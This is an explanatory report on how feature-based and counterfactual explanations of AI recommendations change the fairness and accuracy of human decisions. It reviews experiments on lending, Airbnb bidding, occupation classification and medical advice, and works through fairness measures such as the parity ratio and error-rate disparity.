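# How AI explanations change the fairness of human decisions

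## How explained AI advice enters a decision, and how fair treatment is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends a decision about a person, and a human makes the final decision. In a typical case, a loan officer sees an application labelled "high risk" with a bar chart of reasons. Long bars for low income and a short credit history point towards default, and a short bar for steady employment points the other way. The officer then grants or refuses the loan. Similar systems support decisions in hiring, medicine and criminal justice. Developers often add explanations to the recommendations, partly because of legal duties to explain.

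AI systems that learn from past decisions can reproduce the discrimination in them. A chart explaining the AI's recommendation may change how a loan officer treats applicants from different groups, compared with an officer who sees only the recommendation. The chart might show that the system marks women down, which could lead the officer to correct for it, or it might make an unfair recommendation look well founded. Researchers have studied this in experiments, many with laypeople recruited online, in which participants judge loan applications or job candidates with and without explanations.

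In this report, the decision-maker is the person who sees the recommendation and decides, and the affected person is the applicant, candidate or defendant. Adherence means following the recommendation, and an override is a decision that departs from it. Gender and race are protected features, meaning the law normally prohibits discrimination based on them. A proxy feature is a permitted input that correlates with a protected one, such as attendance at a women's college, which correlates with gender.

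### Two kinds of explanation

A feature-based explanation shows how much each input pushed the AI towards its recommendation. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) showed participants profiles of loan applicants, each with an AI prediction of whether the applicant would repay on time or late. Some participants also saw a bar for each item in the profile, blue if the item pushed the prediction towards on-time repayment and red if it pushed towards late repayment. When the input is text, the explanation can highlight words instead. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked participants whether a short online biography belonged to a professor or a teacher, and coloured the words that weighed most in the AI's prediction. For example, "research"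 might appear in blue, for professor, and "students" in orange, for teacher. Words with more weight had a stronger colour.

LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for producing such displays. Both can work by changing the AI model's inputs and recording its outputs, without access to its internal workings.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain why a model labelled a biography "professor", the program makes many copies of the text with some of the words deleted and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies that stay close to the original more heavily. Each word thereby gets a number: how much its presence raises or lowers the model's output for texts like this one. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

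L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, πₓ measures closeness to the case x, L measures how badly g reproduces f near that case, and Ω penalises complexity. For text, the penalty amounts to a cap on the number of words in the explanation. The result is local: a word that matters a great deal in this biography may matter little in the next. Because of the cap, the decision-maker also sees only the heaviest reasons.

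SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It starts from the model's average prediction, the base value, and divides the distance between that average and the prediction for the case at hand among the inputs:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here φ₀ is the base value and each other φ is the contribution of one input. Suppose a model's estimated risk of default averages 20% over all applicants but is 50% for an applicant with a low income and a short credit history. SHAP divides the 30-point difference between the two inputs. Fixing only the low income brings the average estimate to 30%, and fixing only the short history brings it to 26%. If income enters the calculation first, it accounts for 10 points and credit history for the other 20. If credit history enters first, it accounts for 6 points and income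 for 24. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives income 17 points and credit history 13, and these add to the base value to give the model's estimate (20 + 17 + 13 = 50). With many inputs there are a huge number of orders, so the software approximates the average. LIME's weighted sum has the same additive form, but Lundberg and Lee showed that with its usual settings the weights need not add up exactly to the model's output.

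The choice of an average as the starting point affects how large a bias looks. For a model that is itself a weighted sum of independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee give the contribution of input i as

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

that is, the input's weight times the distance between this applicant's value and the average value. Take a model that adds 10 points of risk for being a woman. If half of the applicants are women, the gender bar is +5 for a woman and −5 for a man. If 80% of them are women, it is +2 for a woman and −8 for a man. The model penalises women by the same 10 points either way, yet an officer with a woman's file open sees a much shorter bar when most applicants are women.

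A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the AI to recommend something else. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who is told that they would have received the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. In its general form, the explanation lists the inputs that led to the score, then states what the score would have been if some of them had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. The explanation does not need to describe the model's internal workings, which may involve millions of variables.

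Wachter and colleagues wrote for people affected by a decision, who may want to understand a refusal, contest it or do better next time. One refusal usually has several valid counterfactuals (a higher income, a smaller loan, perhaps a different gender), and somebody has to choose which to display. Wachter and colleagues suggest basing the choice partly on whether the person can change the variable. This is sensible for an applicant who wants advice, but a designer who applies it strictly will filter out gender and race, and with them the statements that would expose direct discrimination most plainly. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) included such statements in a study of predictions about criminal reoffending. One of its four explanation styles listed changes that would alter the prediction, and for some defendants a change of race was enough.

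### The assumption under test

The case for giving explanations to decision-makers rests on the idea that people have knowledge the model lacks. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a doctor who sees a prediction of flu, along with the symptoms for and against it, and uses medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction. They also described a text classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. Their explanation method, LIME, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic. The word occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Anyone who reads the explanation can see that the classifier is unsound, which they could not tell from its accuracy alone.

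Many researchers extended this reasoning from faulty models to discriminatory ones. Dodge and colleagues wrote that explanations enable people "to identify and address fairness and other issues", and Goyal and colleagues described having humans correct model biases as a goal of the field. Schoeffer and colleagues quoted a similar claim from the business press, that financial companies use explainable AI to make sure their decisions on loan rates are fair. The same paper found no reliable evidence that existing techniques could achieve such aims.

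The assumption involves three steps, each of which can fail separately: the explanation reveals the bias, the decision-maker notices it and overrides the right recommendations, and outcomes across groups become fairer as a result.

Suppose the lending model marks women down indirectly, through the college they attended. The chart then has a bar for college but none for gender, so an officer can see the bias only if they know which colleges mainly admit women. If the chart does have a gender bar, the officer may overlook it or take it for a sound statistical reason. An officer who notices the bias must still decide which refusals to reverse. The chart cannot settle that, because a woman with a long gender bar may be a poor credit risk for other reasons. An officer can also correct mistakes without changing the gap between groups. If equal numbers of women and men apply, granting loans to five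 women and five men whom the AI wrongly rejected makes the decisions more accurate but leaves the difference in acceptance rates the same.

An experiment that measures only one link therefore gives little evidence about the others. A questionnaire can show whether participants noticed a bias, but only their decisions show whether they acted on it and who gained. The instructions can also affect what participants notice. Goyal and colleagues did not mention fairness in the instructions for the first ten loan profiles, to see whether participants would notice a bias unprompted, and raised it only before the next ten.

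### Perceived fairness and fair outcomes

Perceived fairness is how fair people say the AI or its procedure is. Schoeffer and colleagues measured it by asking participants how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the AI's procedures were free of bias, that the procedures upheld ethical and moral standards, and that it was fair to consider the highlighted words. They averaged each participant's answers to get a score. They asked these questions after participants had made all their decisions, so that the questions could not influence the decisions. Participants who had seen no explanations were not asked, because they had no basis for judging the procedure.

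Dodge and colleagues studied only perceptions of fairness. More than 160 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the fairness of a model trained on data from COMPAS, a commercial system that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Some judged a model trained on the raw data, and others judged a version built after a statistical correction that changed the model's weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036, close to zero. The study tested whether people could perceive this difference in bias and whether some styles of explanation made it easier to see. The participants made no decisions about the defendants, so the study has no outcomes to compare.

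Distributive fairness is fairness of outcomes across groups, and researchers measure it on the decisions themselves. It can diverge from perceived fairness, as later experiments found. Two measures of it appear throughout the literature. The simpler one is the parity ratio:

parity ratio = acceptance rate of the disadvantaged group ÷ acceptance rate of the advantaged group

A ratio of 1 means equal acceptance rates. The usual threshold of 0.8 comes from US employment law, where the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) sets out a four-fifths rule in its guidelines on employee selection. Federal enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The rule is a rough guide, so smaller differences may still count if they are both statistically and practically significant,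 and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda included rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, though other agencies could keep applying them. Law360, in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The federal government's personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Researchers who use 0.8 as a benchmark do not depend on its legal force, and they also apply it outside employment, as Goyal and colleagues did for loans.

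The warning about small numbers also applies to experiments. Each set of ten profiles in Goyal and colleagues' study included five women and five men. The AI predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time, so its parity ratio was 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. A participant who followed every recommendation except one, and accepted a third woman, would reach a ratio of 1. Because a single decision can change the ratio this much, it is meaningful only when calculated over the decisions of many participants.

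The parity ratio also takes no account of whether the decisions were right. An officer who accepted women and men by tossing a coin would score close to 1. Error-rate disparity brings correctness in. It is the difference between two groups in how often decision-makers get their members wrong in a given direction:

error-rate disparity = | error rate for group A − error rate for group B |

In lending, the relevant error is usually refusing people who would have repaid. Schoeffer and colleagues measured two types of error, mistaking professors for teachers and mistaking teachers for professors. They picked 14 biographies on which the AI's mistakes followed gender stereotypes. Four of the seven women were professors, and the AI labelled three of them as teachers, an error rate of 75%. It labelled all three male professors correctly, so the disparity between women and men was 0.75. The AI also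 labelled three of the four male teachers as professors but none of the female teachers, so the disparity for this type of error was also 0.75. A participant who accepted all 14 recommendations would reproduce both disparities.

### Four ways to follow or override

Error-rate disparity also has a weakness as a measure of fairness, because adding a mistake can reduce it more than correcting one. In the same biographies, a participant who corrects the AI on one of the misclassified women professors cuts the women's error rate to 50% and the disparity to 0.50. Another participant leaves those mistakes alone and wrongly relabels one of the three male professors as a teacher, which raises the men's error rate to 33% and cuts the disparity to 0.42.

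Schoeffer and colleagues sort every decision by whether the AI's advice was right and whether the decision-maker followed it.

| | Decision-maker follows the AI | Decision-maker departs from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| AI is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

The accuracy of the final decisions is the share of correct adherence plus the share of corrective overrides. A safeguard against bias requires discernment, which means that decision-makers override a larger proportion of wrong recommendations than of right ones. A rise in total overrides does not show discernment. In the biography task, for example, the AI was right in 8 of 14 cases. A participant who overrode half of its recommendations at random could expect to correct three of its six mistakes and reverse four of its eight correct answers, leaving 7 of 14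 decisions right.

Accuracy can also change without anyone getting better at spotting errors. If explanations only make people follow the AI more often, accuracy rises when the AI is mostly right and falls when it is mostly wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues raise this point about earlier studies that reported accuracy gains from explanations.

The table requires knowing the right answer, which real lenders often don't, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Experimenters avoid this problem by using past cases with known results. The repayment records in the study by Goyal and colleagues came from Prosper, a lending website, and the biographies came from a public dataset that records each person's occupation.

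### Isolating the effect of the explanation

In an invented experiment, decision-makers assess loan applications from 100 women and 100 men. With AI recommendations but no explanations, they accept 45 women and 60 men, so the parity ratio, the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's, is 0.75. A comparable group of decision-makers receives the same recommendations with explanations and accepts 42 women and 60 men, which lowers the ratio to 0.70. If chance can be ruled out, the explanations led to three fewer women getting loans, since nothing else differed between the groups.

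Now suppose that the researchers had left out the group with unexplained recommendations, and had compared explained advice with people who decided without any AI. A full set of results might look like this:

| What decision-makers saw | Women accepted (of 100) | Men accepted (of 100) | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application only | 51 | 60 | 0.85 |
| The application and the AI recommendation | 45 | 60 | 0.75 |
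| The application, the recommendation and an explanation | 42 | 60 | 0.70 |

The ratio drops from 0.85 to 0.70. The middle row, where people saw the recommendation without an explanation, lets the researchers attribute 0.10 of that drop to the recommendation and 0.05 to the explanation. Without that row, they might attribute the whole drop to explained advice. They could also miss a benefit of the explanation. If biased advice lowers the ratio and the explanation restores part of the loss, they would report that explained AI harms women, although the explanation helped them. Comparing decisions with the AI's own output can't replace the middle group, because people depart from AI advice for their own reasons even when they see no explanation.

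Even the complete design doesn't show whether the explanation made the decisions about the three women more or less accurate. The parity ratio is 0.70 whether or not they would have repaid. The AI had presumably recommended refusal, and the decision-makers without explanations had overridden it. If the women would have repaid, the explanation turned three corrective overrides into detrimental adherence. If they would have defaulted, it turned three detrimental overrides into correct adherence, so the less equal result is also more accurate.

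Researchers adapt the study design to their question. Schoeffer and colleagues randomly assigned 600 people to three groups that all received the same AI recommendations. One group saw no explanations, one saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the occupation, and one saw explanations that highlighted words associated with gender. Differences between the groups can be traced to the highlighting. Goyal and colleagues also compared separate groups with and without explanations, but to test the effect of disclosing the AI's bias, they compared each participant's decisions before and after the disclosure. This second kind of comparison needs fewer people, though practice or fatigue can account for part of any change.

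Sample size limits what any of these designs can detect. In the invented experiment, chance could easily produce a difference between 45 and 42 women out of 100. To have an 80% probability of detecting a true difference of that size at the conventional 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 4,300 decisions on women in each group. The study by Schoeffer and colleagues, with 14 biographies and 600 participants, has about 1,400 decisions on women per group. That is enough to detect a shift of roughly five percentage points, or only a somewhat larger one if decisions by the same participant resemble one another.

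## Explanations that make biased advice more persuasive

People are more likely to follow a recommendation when it comes with a reason, whether or not the recommendation is right. For example, an AI wrongly predicts that a woman will default on a loan, and a chart shows that her low income and short credit history drove the prediction. The loan officer had already seen both facts in her application and was inclined to accept her, but the chart makes the prediction look sound, so the officer refuses her. If the AI makes this mistake more often with women than with men, such explanations lead officers to wrongly refuse more women than men.

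Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, express this mechanism as a formula. With two possible outcomes, such as repayment and default, it reduces to

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × μ/(1 − μ) × e^(λq)

Here μ is the AI's accuracy, q is how good the explanation seems to the reader, and λ is how strongly the reader responds to good explanations. Without the last factor, this is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. If a loan officer puts the risk of default at 40% and an AI that is right 70% of the time predicts default, Bayes' rule raises the officer's estimate to 61%. If a convincing explanation also multiplies the odds by 1.5, the estimate rises to 70%. An officer who refuses anyone with a risk above two-thirds would then refuse a loan they would have granted without the explanation.

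Making advice more persuasive would be useful if better explanations came with better advice. They often do when people advise each other, because someone who is guessing tends to hesitate and hedge. Khanna and colleagues assume that a language model's explanations lack this signal, since the model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. Similarly, a SHAP display explains a wrong prediction as completely as a right one, because the contributions add up to the prediction in both cases.

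A display that includes race or gender might still have the opposite effect, if the reader notices the bias and discounts the advice.

### Bidding on Airbnb listings

In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) recruited 678 workers on Mechanical Turk to play travel agents booking one night in New York City for a client. For each listing, participants saw the client's budget of $200 or $250 and 21 facts about the host, the home and its reviews, including the host's race, and then made a bid. The host had a hidden asking price, the listing's real price on Airbnb. If the bid reached it, the agent earned half the difference between the budget and the bid. With a budget of $200 and an asking price of $120, a bid of $130 would earn the agent $35, and a bid of $110 would earn nothing. The best strategy was to predict the asking price and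 bid no more than necessary. The bids affect the hosts, who get less money from a lower bid, or no booking at all.

The listings came from a December 2021 dataset, in which the researchers identified 876 with Black hosts and 3,008 with White hosts. The average price was $136.50 a night for Black hosts and $196.80 for White hosts. Part of this gap reflected differences between the homes. When the researchers matched listings on features such as size, neighbourhood and review scores, the averages were $134.60 and $161.80.

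A control group bid without any AI. The other four groups saw an asking price predicted by either a low-bias or a high-bias model, with or without a SHAP explanation. Both models were linear, but the researchers built the low-bias one with an algorithm that kept its predictions nearly independent of the host's race. The explanation coloured each fact red if it raised the predicted price and blue if it lowered it, with darker colours for larger effects. The researchers checked by hand that the explanations shown to participants consistently displayed a relatively large price reduction for Black hosts under the high-bias model and very little effect of race under the low-bias model.

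SHAP measures each feature's effect relative to an average, so the bias may have been easier to see on some profiles than on others. About 23% of the listings in the dataset had Black hosts. If the average reflected that share, the explanation for a model that predicts $20 less for a Black host would show −$15.50 in dark blue on a Black host's profile, but only +$4.50 in pale red on a White host's.

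In the first phase, each participant bid on ten listings, two of which formed a matched pair. After bidding on one of the pair, participants learned that it was no longer available and that a very similar listing nearby had a host of a different race. Their earlier bid stayed on the screen. In the second phase, everyone bid on ten more listings without AI help. Participants learned the results of their bids only at the end.

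To measure the fairness of the bids, Wang and colleagues used demographic disparity:

demographic disparity = average of (bid ÷ budget) for Black hosts − average of (bid ÷ budget) for White hosts

Zero means equal treatment on average. A value of −0.05 means that a participant offered Black hosts less by 5% of the budget, or $10 on a budget of $200. These were the medians in the first phase:

| Participants | All ten listings | Matched pair |
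|---|---|---|
| Low-bias AI | −0.004 | −0.008 |
| High-bias AI | −0.082 | −0.032 |
| AI without explanations | −0.011 | 0 |
| AI with explanations | −0.023 | −0.036 |

Across participants with and without explanations, the more biased AI led to lower bids for Black hosts (p < 0.001 for both sets of listings). Across both levels of bias, explanations also led to lower bids for Black hosts (p = 0.025 for all listings and p = 0.032 for the matched pair). On a budget of $200, the median participant without explanations offered the two matched hosts the same amount, while the median participant with explanations offered the Black host $7.20 less. Goyal and colleagues also found lower parity with explanations in their loan experiment. Participants' bids were still less biased than the AI's predictions.

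### Disparate interactions

Explanations could widen the gap between groups by making people follow a biased AI more closely in every case, or by making them follow it more closely for one group than for the other. To look for the unequal kind of effect, Wang and colleagues measured the AI's influence on each bid:

AI influence = (bid − control bid) ÷ (AI price − control bid)

The control bid is the average bid on the same listing by participants who had no AI. If the control bid is $130 and the AI predicts $100, a bid of $115 is halfway between them, so the influence is 0.5. An influence of 0 means the participant ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its price.

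For example, two similar listings might each have a control bid of $130, while the AI predicts $100 for the one with a Black host and $120 for the one with a White host. If the AI's influence is 0.5 for both, the bids are $115 and $125, a gap of $10. If explanations raise the influence to 0.6 for both, the bids fall to $112 and $124 and the gap grows to $12, even though the participant gives the AI equal weight for both hosts. If the influence rises to 0.6 only for the Black host, the gap grows to $13.

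Green and Chen (2019) named this unequal response in *Disparate Interactions*. They asked 554 people to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial. Some participants also saw a prediction from a risk assessment tool that did not use race as an input. When the prediction was lower than the average estimate of people without the tool, its influence was almost the same for Black and White defendants. When it was higher, participants raised their estimates more readily for Black defendants (an influence of 0.68) than for White defendants (0.54; p = 0.02).

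Participants also predicted a higher risk than the tool did in 30% of cases with Black defendants and 22% of cases with White ones. Green and Chen attributed this to features such as prior arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. The tool had already taken criminal history into account, so participants in effect counted it twice. They were also unable to judge the tool's fairness. Their ratings of it had no significant relationship with the difference between the tool's false positive rates for Black and White defendants. None of the participants saw an explanation, so disparate interactions can arise without one.

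Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when the AI's price was below the control bid. The high-bias AI pulled bids down more for Black hosts than for White hosts, with a median difference in influence of 0.092, compared with −0.004 for the low-bias AI (p < 0.001). The median difference was 0 without explanations and 0.045 with them, which is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.061). When the AI's price was above the control bid, they reported an effect of the AI's bias but no effect of explanations. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that explanations widened the gap in bids, but it does not establish that they did so through disparate interactions.

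### Did participants rationalise the bias?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations did more to make participants justify the AI's bias, as a hidden pattern in the data, than to make them aware of it. This would explain why showing participants the bias did not help. But the researchers inferred the justification from the bids alone and did not measure what participants thought of the race effect.

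Participants may simply have followed the biased advice to earn more money. They earned more if they predicted prices accurately, and Black hosts in the dataset did charge less, so an explanation that showed a lower price for Black hosts gave participants information they could profit from. Using that information is still discrimination, since the host receives a lower offer because of race, but participants could do it without believing that the AI was fair.

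The results of the second phase count somewhat against both readings. Once the AI was gone, disparity did not differ significantly between the five groups. People who had accepted race as a guide to prices would presumably have kept using it. Participants may instead have relied on the AI's price only while they could see it. Wang and colleagues point out that participants got no feedback on whether the AI's patterns were reliable, and that ten listings may be too few to learn from. Other studies have found effects that last after the AI's help ends.

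The main result is also fragile. Across all ten listings, explanations moved the median by 0.012, or $2.40 of a $200 budget. This is less than a sixth of the difference between the two levels of bias. The shift for the matched hosts is larger, but it comes from a single pair of listings. That pair is also among the ten, so the two p-values are not independent.

The researchers excluded 219 of the 678 participants, almost a third, for failing an attention check or bidding less than $20 on any listing, and analysed the remaining 459. Because bids were also the outcome of the experiment, the $20 rule could have removed different kinds of people from different groups. The stakes were also low, since a $35 reward in the game was worth 17.5 cents in real money and no real host lost a booking.

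The test of explanations also pooled the two levels of bias, which is a problem because if explanations make biased advice more persuasive, they should do most of their harm with the high-bias AI. Wang and colleagues list no significant difference between the group that used the high-bias AI with explanations and the group that used it without them. With about 90 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference, but this more specific prediction remains unconfirmed.

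### Persuasion in other tasks

There is stronger evidence that explanations make wrong advice more persuasive in general. Khanna and colleagues had 257 medical students in Wuhan each choose medication for 15 patients from five options. Before and after seeing advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, the students divided 100 percentage points among the options according to how likely they thought each was to be right. Their accuracy was the share they gave to the correct option. About half of the students saw only a recommendation, and the others also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning. The AI was right in 73% of cases, while the students had answered 62% of similar questions correctly on their own in an earlier test.

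When the AI was right, explanations raised the students' accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 9.4%. Because the AI was usually right, accuracy rose 3.3 points overall. Explanations also made the students more confident in their answers when the AI's advice was wrong.

Explanations reduced accuracy most when a student had initially favoured the correct drug and the AI then recommended a wrong one. In these cases, accuracy was 35.7% without explanations and 21.3% with them. Explanations thus made students less likely to overrule the AI when their own first choice was right. A loan officer who has correctly judged that a woman will repay is in the same position when a biased AI predicts that she will default.

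Khanna and colleagues also used how far the students changed their minds to calculate how accurate they must have believed the AI to be. With explanations, the students acted as if it were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Most of this excess trust was present even without explanations, when the figures were 84% and 76%.

Stating the AI's uncertainty did not solve the problem. Explanations of wrong advice lowered performance by 6.6 points for students who saw the AI's top two options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, compared with 3.1 points when the AI named a single drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make the harm worse, but the standard errors are large enough that the difference could be due to chance.

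*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, and correct explanations did not significantly improve it.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often, but accuracy did not change, apparently because people also followed more of its wrong predictions. Even plainly worded reasons can therefore make people more likely to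 follow bad advice, and the extremely persuasive style did not increase adherence any further.

An accurate explanation can still mislead. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students analysed chest X-rays with AI help. When the AI was wrong, explanations with correct content led them to agree with it. A chart explaining an AI's loan prediction could mislead in the same way if it accurately showed a woman's low income beneath a wrong prediction that she would default.

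In a field experiment with real selection decisions, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*) had 72 experts and 156 community screeners assess 48 proposals for a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. They compared screening without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, and with recommendations plus written reasons. The reasons made no significant difference for objective criteria. For subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons, and experts and non-experts responded similarly.

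*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later paper on the experiment by the same team, found that AI recommendations improved the quality of screening, but adding reasons did not improve it further. According to the newest version of the findings, reported by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reasons made screeners especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, so they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. These results are not broken down by applicant group, but they suggest that a biased AI's reasons could be especially harmful in hiring, where many rejections rest on subjective criteria that are hard to check.

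Experience may protect some readers, although it made little difference in the MIT Solve experiment. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model made lay people more accurate at diagnosing skin conditions when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, while experienced primary care doctors benefited either way. The AI was balanced across skin tones, and its help reduced disparities in diagnosis between them.

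### When the AI is less accurate for one group

If an AI is right more often for one group than for another, explanations can widen the gap in the accuracy of human decisions, even when they are equally persuasive for both groups. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. If these effects were the same in both groups, and the AI was right for 80% of group A and 60% of group B, explanations would raise accuracy by about 4.1 points for group A and 1.8 points for group B.

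gain for group A = 0.8 × 6.3 − 0.2 × 4.9 ≈ 4.1 points

gain for group B = 0.6 × 6.3 − 0.4 × 4.9 ≈ 1.8 points

| | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (AI right for 80%) | 72.8% | 76.8% |
| Group B (AI right for 60%) | 58.2% | 60.0% |

Decisions become more accurate for both groups, but the gap between the groups grows from 14.6 points to about 17. Anyone who looked only at average accuracy would consider the explanations a success.

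Under the same assumptions, explanations make decisions less accurate for any group in which the AI is right less than 44% of the time. The AI's accuracy can fall that low for a group when its mistakes follow a stereotype. In the biographies that Schoeffer and colleagues selected, the AI correctly identified only one of the four female professors. At that rate, explanations would lower accuracy by about 2 points for female professors and raise it by 6.3 points for the male professors, all of whom the AI identified correctly.

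The assumption of equal effects may well be wrong. Among the medical students, the effect of an explanation depended heavily on whether they had favoured the correct drug beforehand, and decision-makers may judge one group more accurately than another without advice. Disparate interactions would also make the effects unequal. If people accept wrong advice more readily when it is about group B, explanations could make that group lose more than 4.9 points for each wrong recommendation, and the gap would widen further.

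## How the highlighted features change whose recommendations are overridden

In the Airbnb experiment, explanations could show that a model set lower prices for Black hosts, yet participants who saw explanations offered those hosts less. By contrast, when Schoeffer and colleagues highlighted words in biographies that pointed to gender, participants rejected more of the AI's advice, and the gap between the error rates for women and men shrank. The gap grew when the highlighted words pointed to the job instead. Neither kind of highlighting made the decisions more accurate.

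### Two vocabularies, one set of recommendations

All participants received the same recommendations, so only the highlighting differed between groups. To do this with real explanations, Schoeffer and colleagues trained two models on different vocabularies and then looked for biographies on which the models agreed.

Both vocabularies came from the 5,000 most common words in the biographies, and no word was in both. A word counted as task-relevant if it was more common in the biographies of professors or teachers than in those of any of the 26 other occupations, for both women and men. This gave 543 words, including "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". For the gendered vocabulary, the researchers trained a separate model to predict a person's gender and kept the 5% of words with the most weight. These 214 words included pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance", "art" and "engineering",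 which correlate with gender without referring to it.

The researchers then searched 16,221 biographies that neither model had trained on. They kept those of 50 to 100 words on which the models recommended the same occupation with similar confidence, and on which neither model was more than 80% confident. That left 690. They discarded biographies that were too easy, and those in which one model's display had many more highlighted words than the other's, and finally voted on 14:

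| Person | True occupation | AI recommendation | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Teacher | Teacher | 3 |
| Woman | Professor | Teacher (wrong) | 3 |
| Woman | Professor | Professor | 1 |
| Man | Professor | Professor | 3 |
| Man | Teacher | Professor (wrong) | 3 |
| Man | Teacher | Teacher | 1 |

Most of the recommendations followed the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women, but two correctly went against it. Participants saw both among the first five biographies, so that they would not conclude that the AI simply sorted people by gender. Gender in the dataset is inferred from the pronouns "she" and "he", so the results don't cover non-binary people.

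The 600 participants were laypeople recruited through Prolific, a website for online research, and earned a £0.05 bonus for each correct answer. All of them could read the pronouns in the biographies, whichever words were highlighted.

### More overrides without better judgement

Participants were right in 59.5% of cases without highlights, 56.9% with task-relevant highlights and 58.0% with gendered highlights. The differences are not significant (p = 0.26). With about 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence intervals rule out an accuracy gain of more than about one percentage point from either kind of highlighting.

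The published figures add up only if they leave out the two biographies on which the AI went against the stereotype. On the other 12, the AI was right exactly half of the time, so a participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 50%. The percentages that Schoeffer and colleagues report for each type of override then give the following rates:

| Highlighted words | All recommendations overridden | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden |
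|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 50% | 31% |
| Task-relevant | 39.0% | 46% | 32% |
| Gendered | 43.5% | 51% | 36% |

All three groups had some discernment, because they overrode wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Highlights did not improve it.

Participants' override rate was 4.5 percentage points higher with gendered highlights than with task-relevant ones (p = 0.005). The difference between gendered highlights and no highlights was about 3 points and was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.082). Roughly three-quarters of those additional overrides reversed correct advice, and the rise in these detrimental overrides was itself significant (p = 0.012).

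The experiment excluded easy biographies, which left participants with little to help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. People might spot more mistakes in clearer cases. The AI was also wrong half of the time, so a random override was as likely to help as to harm. If the AI had been right in 87% of cases, and gendered highlights had changed the override rates as they did in the experiment (from 31% to 36% for right recommendations and from 50% to 51% for wrong ones), accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points instead of 1.5.

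### How errors moved from women to men

The gap in error rates between two groups can close without reducing the total number of mistakes. Suppose 50 women and 50 men apply for loans, and all of them would repay. Loan officers wrongly refuse 20 of the women and 10 of the men when they see no explanation, and 15 of each when they see one.

| | Women wrongly refused | Men wrongly refused | Total errors | Error-rate disparity |
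|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 30 | 20 points |
| With explanation | 15 of 50 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 30 | 0 points |

The disparity disappears, although the officers make 30 mistakes in both cases. Five errors have moved from women to men.

Something very similar happened with the biographies. These are the rates at which participants mistook professors for teachers, which Schoeffer and colleagues call demotions because they assume that professors have a higher status:

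| Highlighted words | Female professors called teachers | Male professors called teachers | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 21.9% | 19.3 points |
| Task-relevant | 41.1% | 17.0% | 24.1 points |
| Gendered | 36.6% | 26.9% | 9.7 points |

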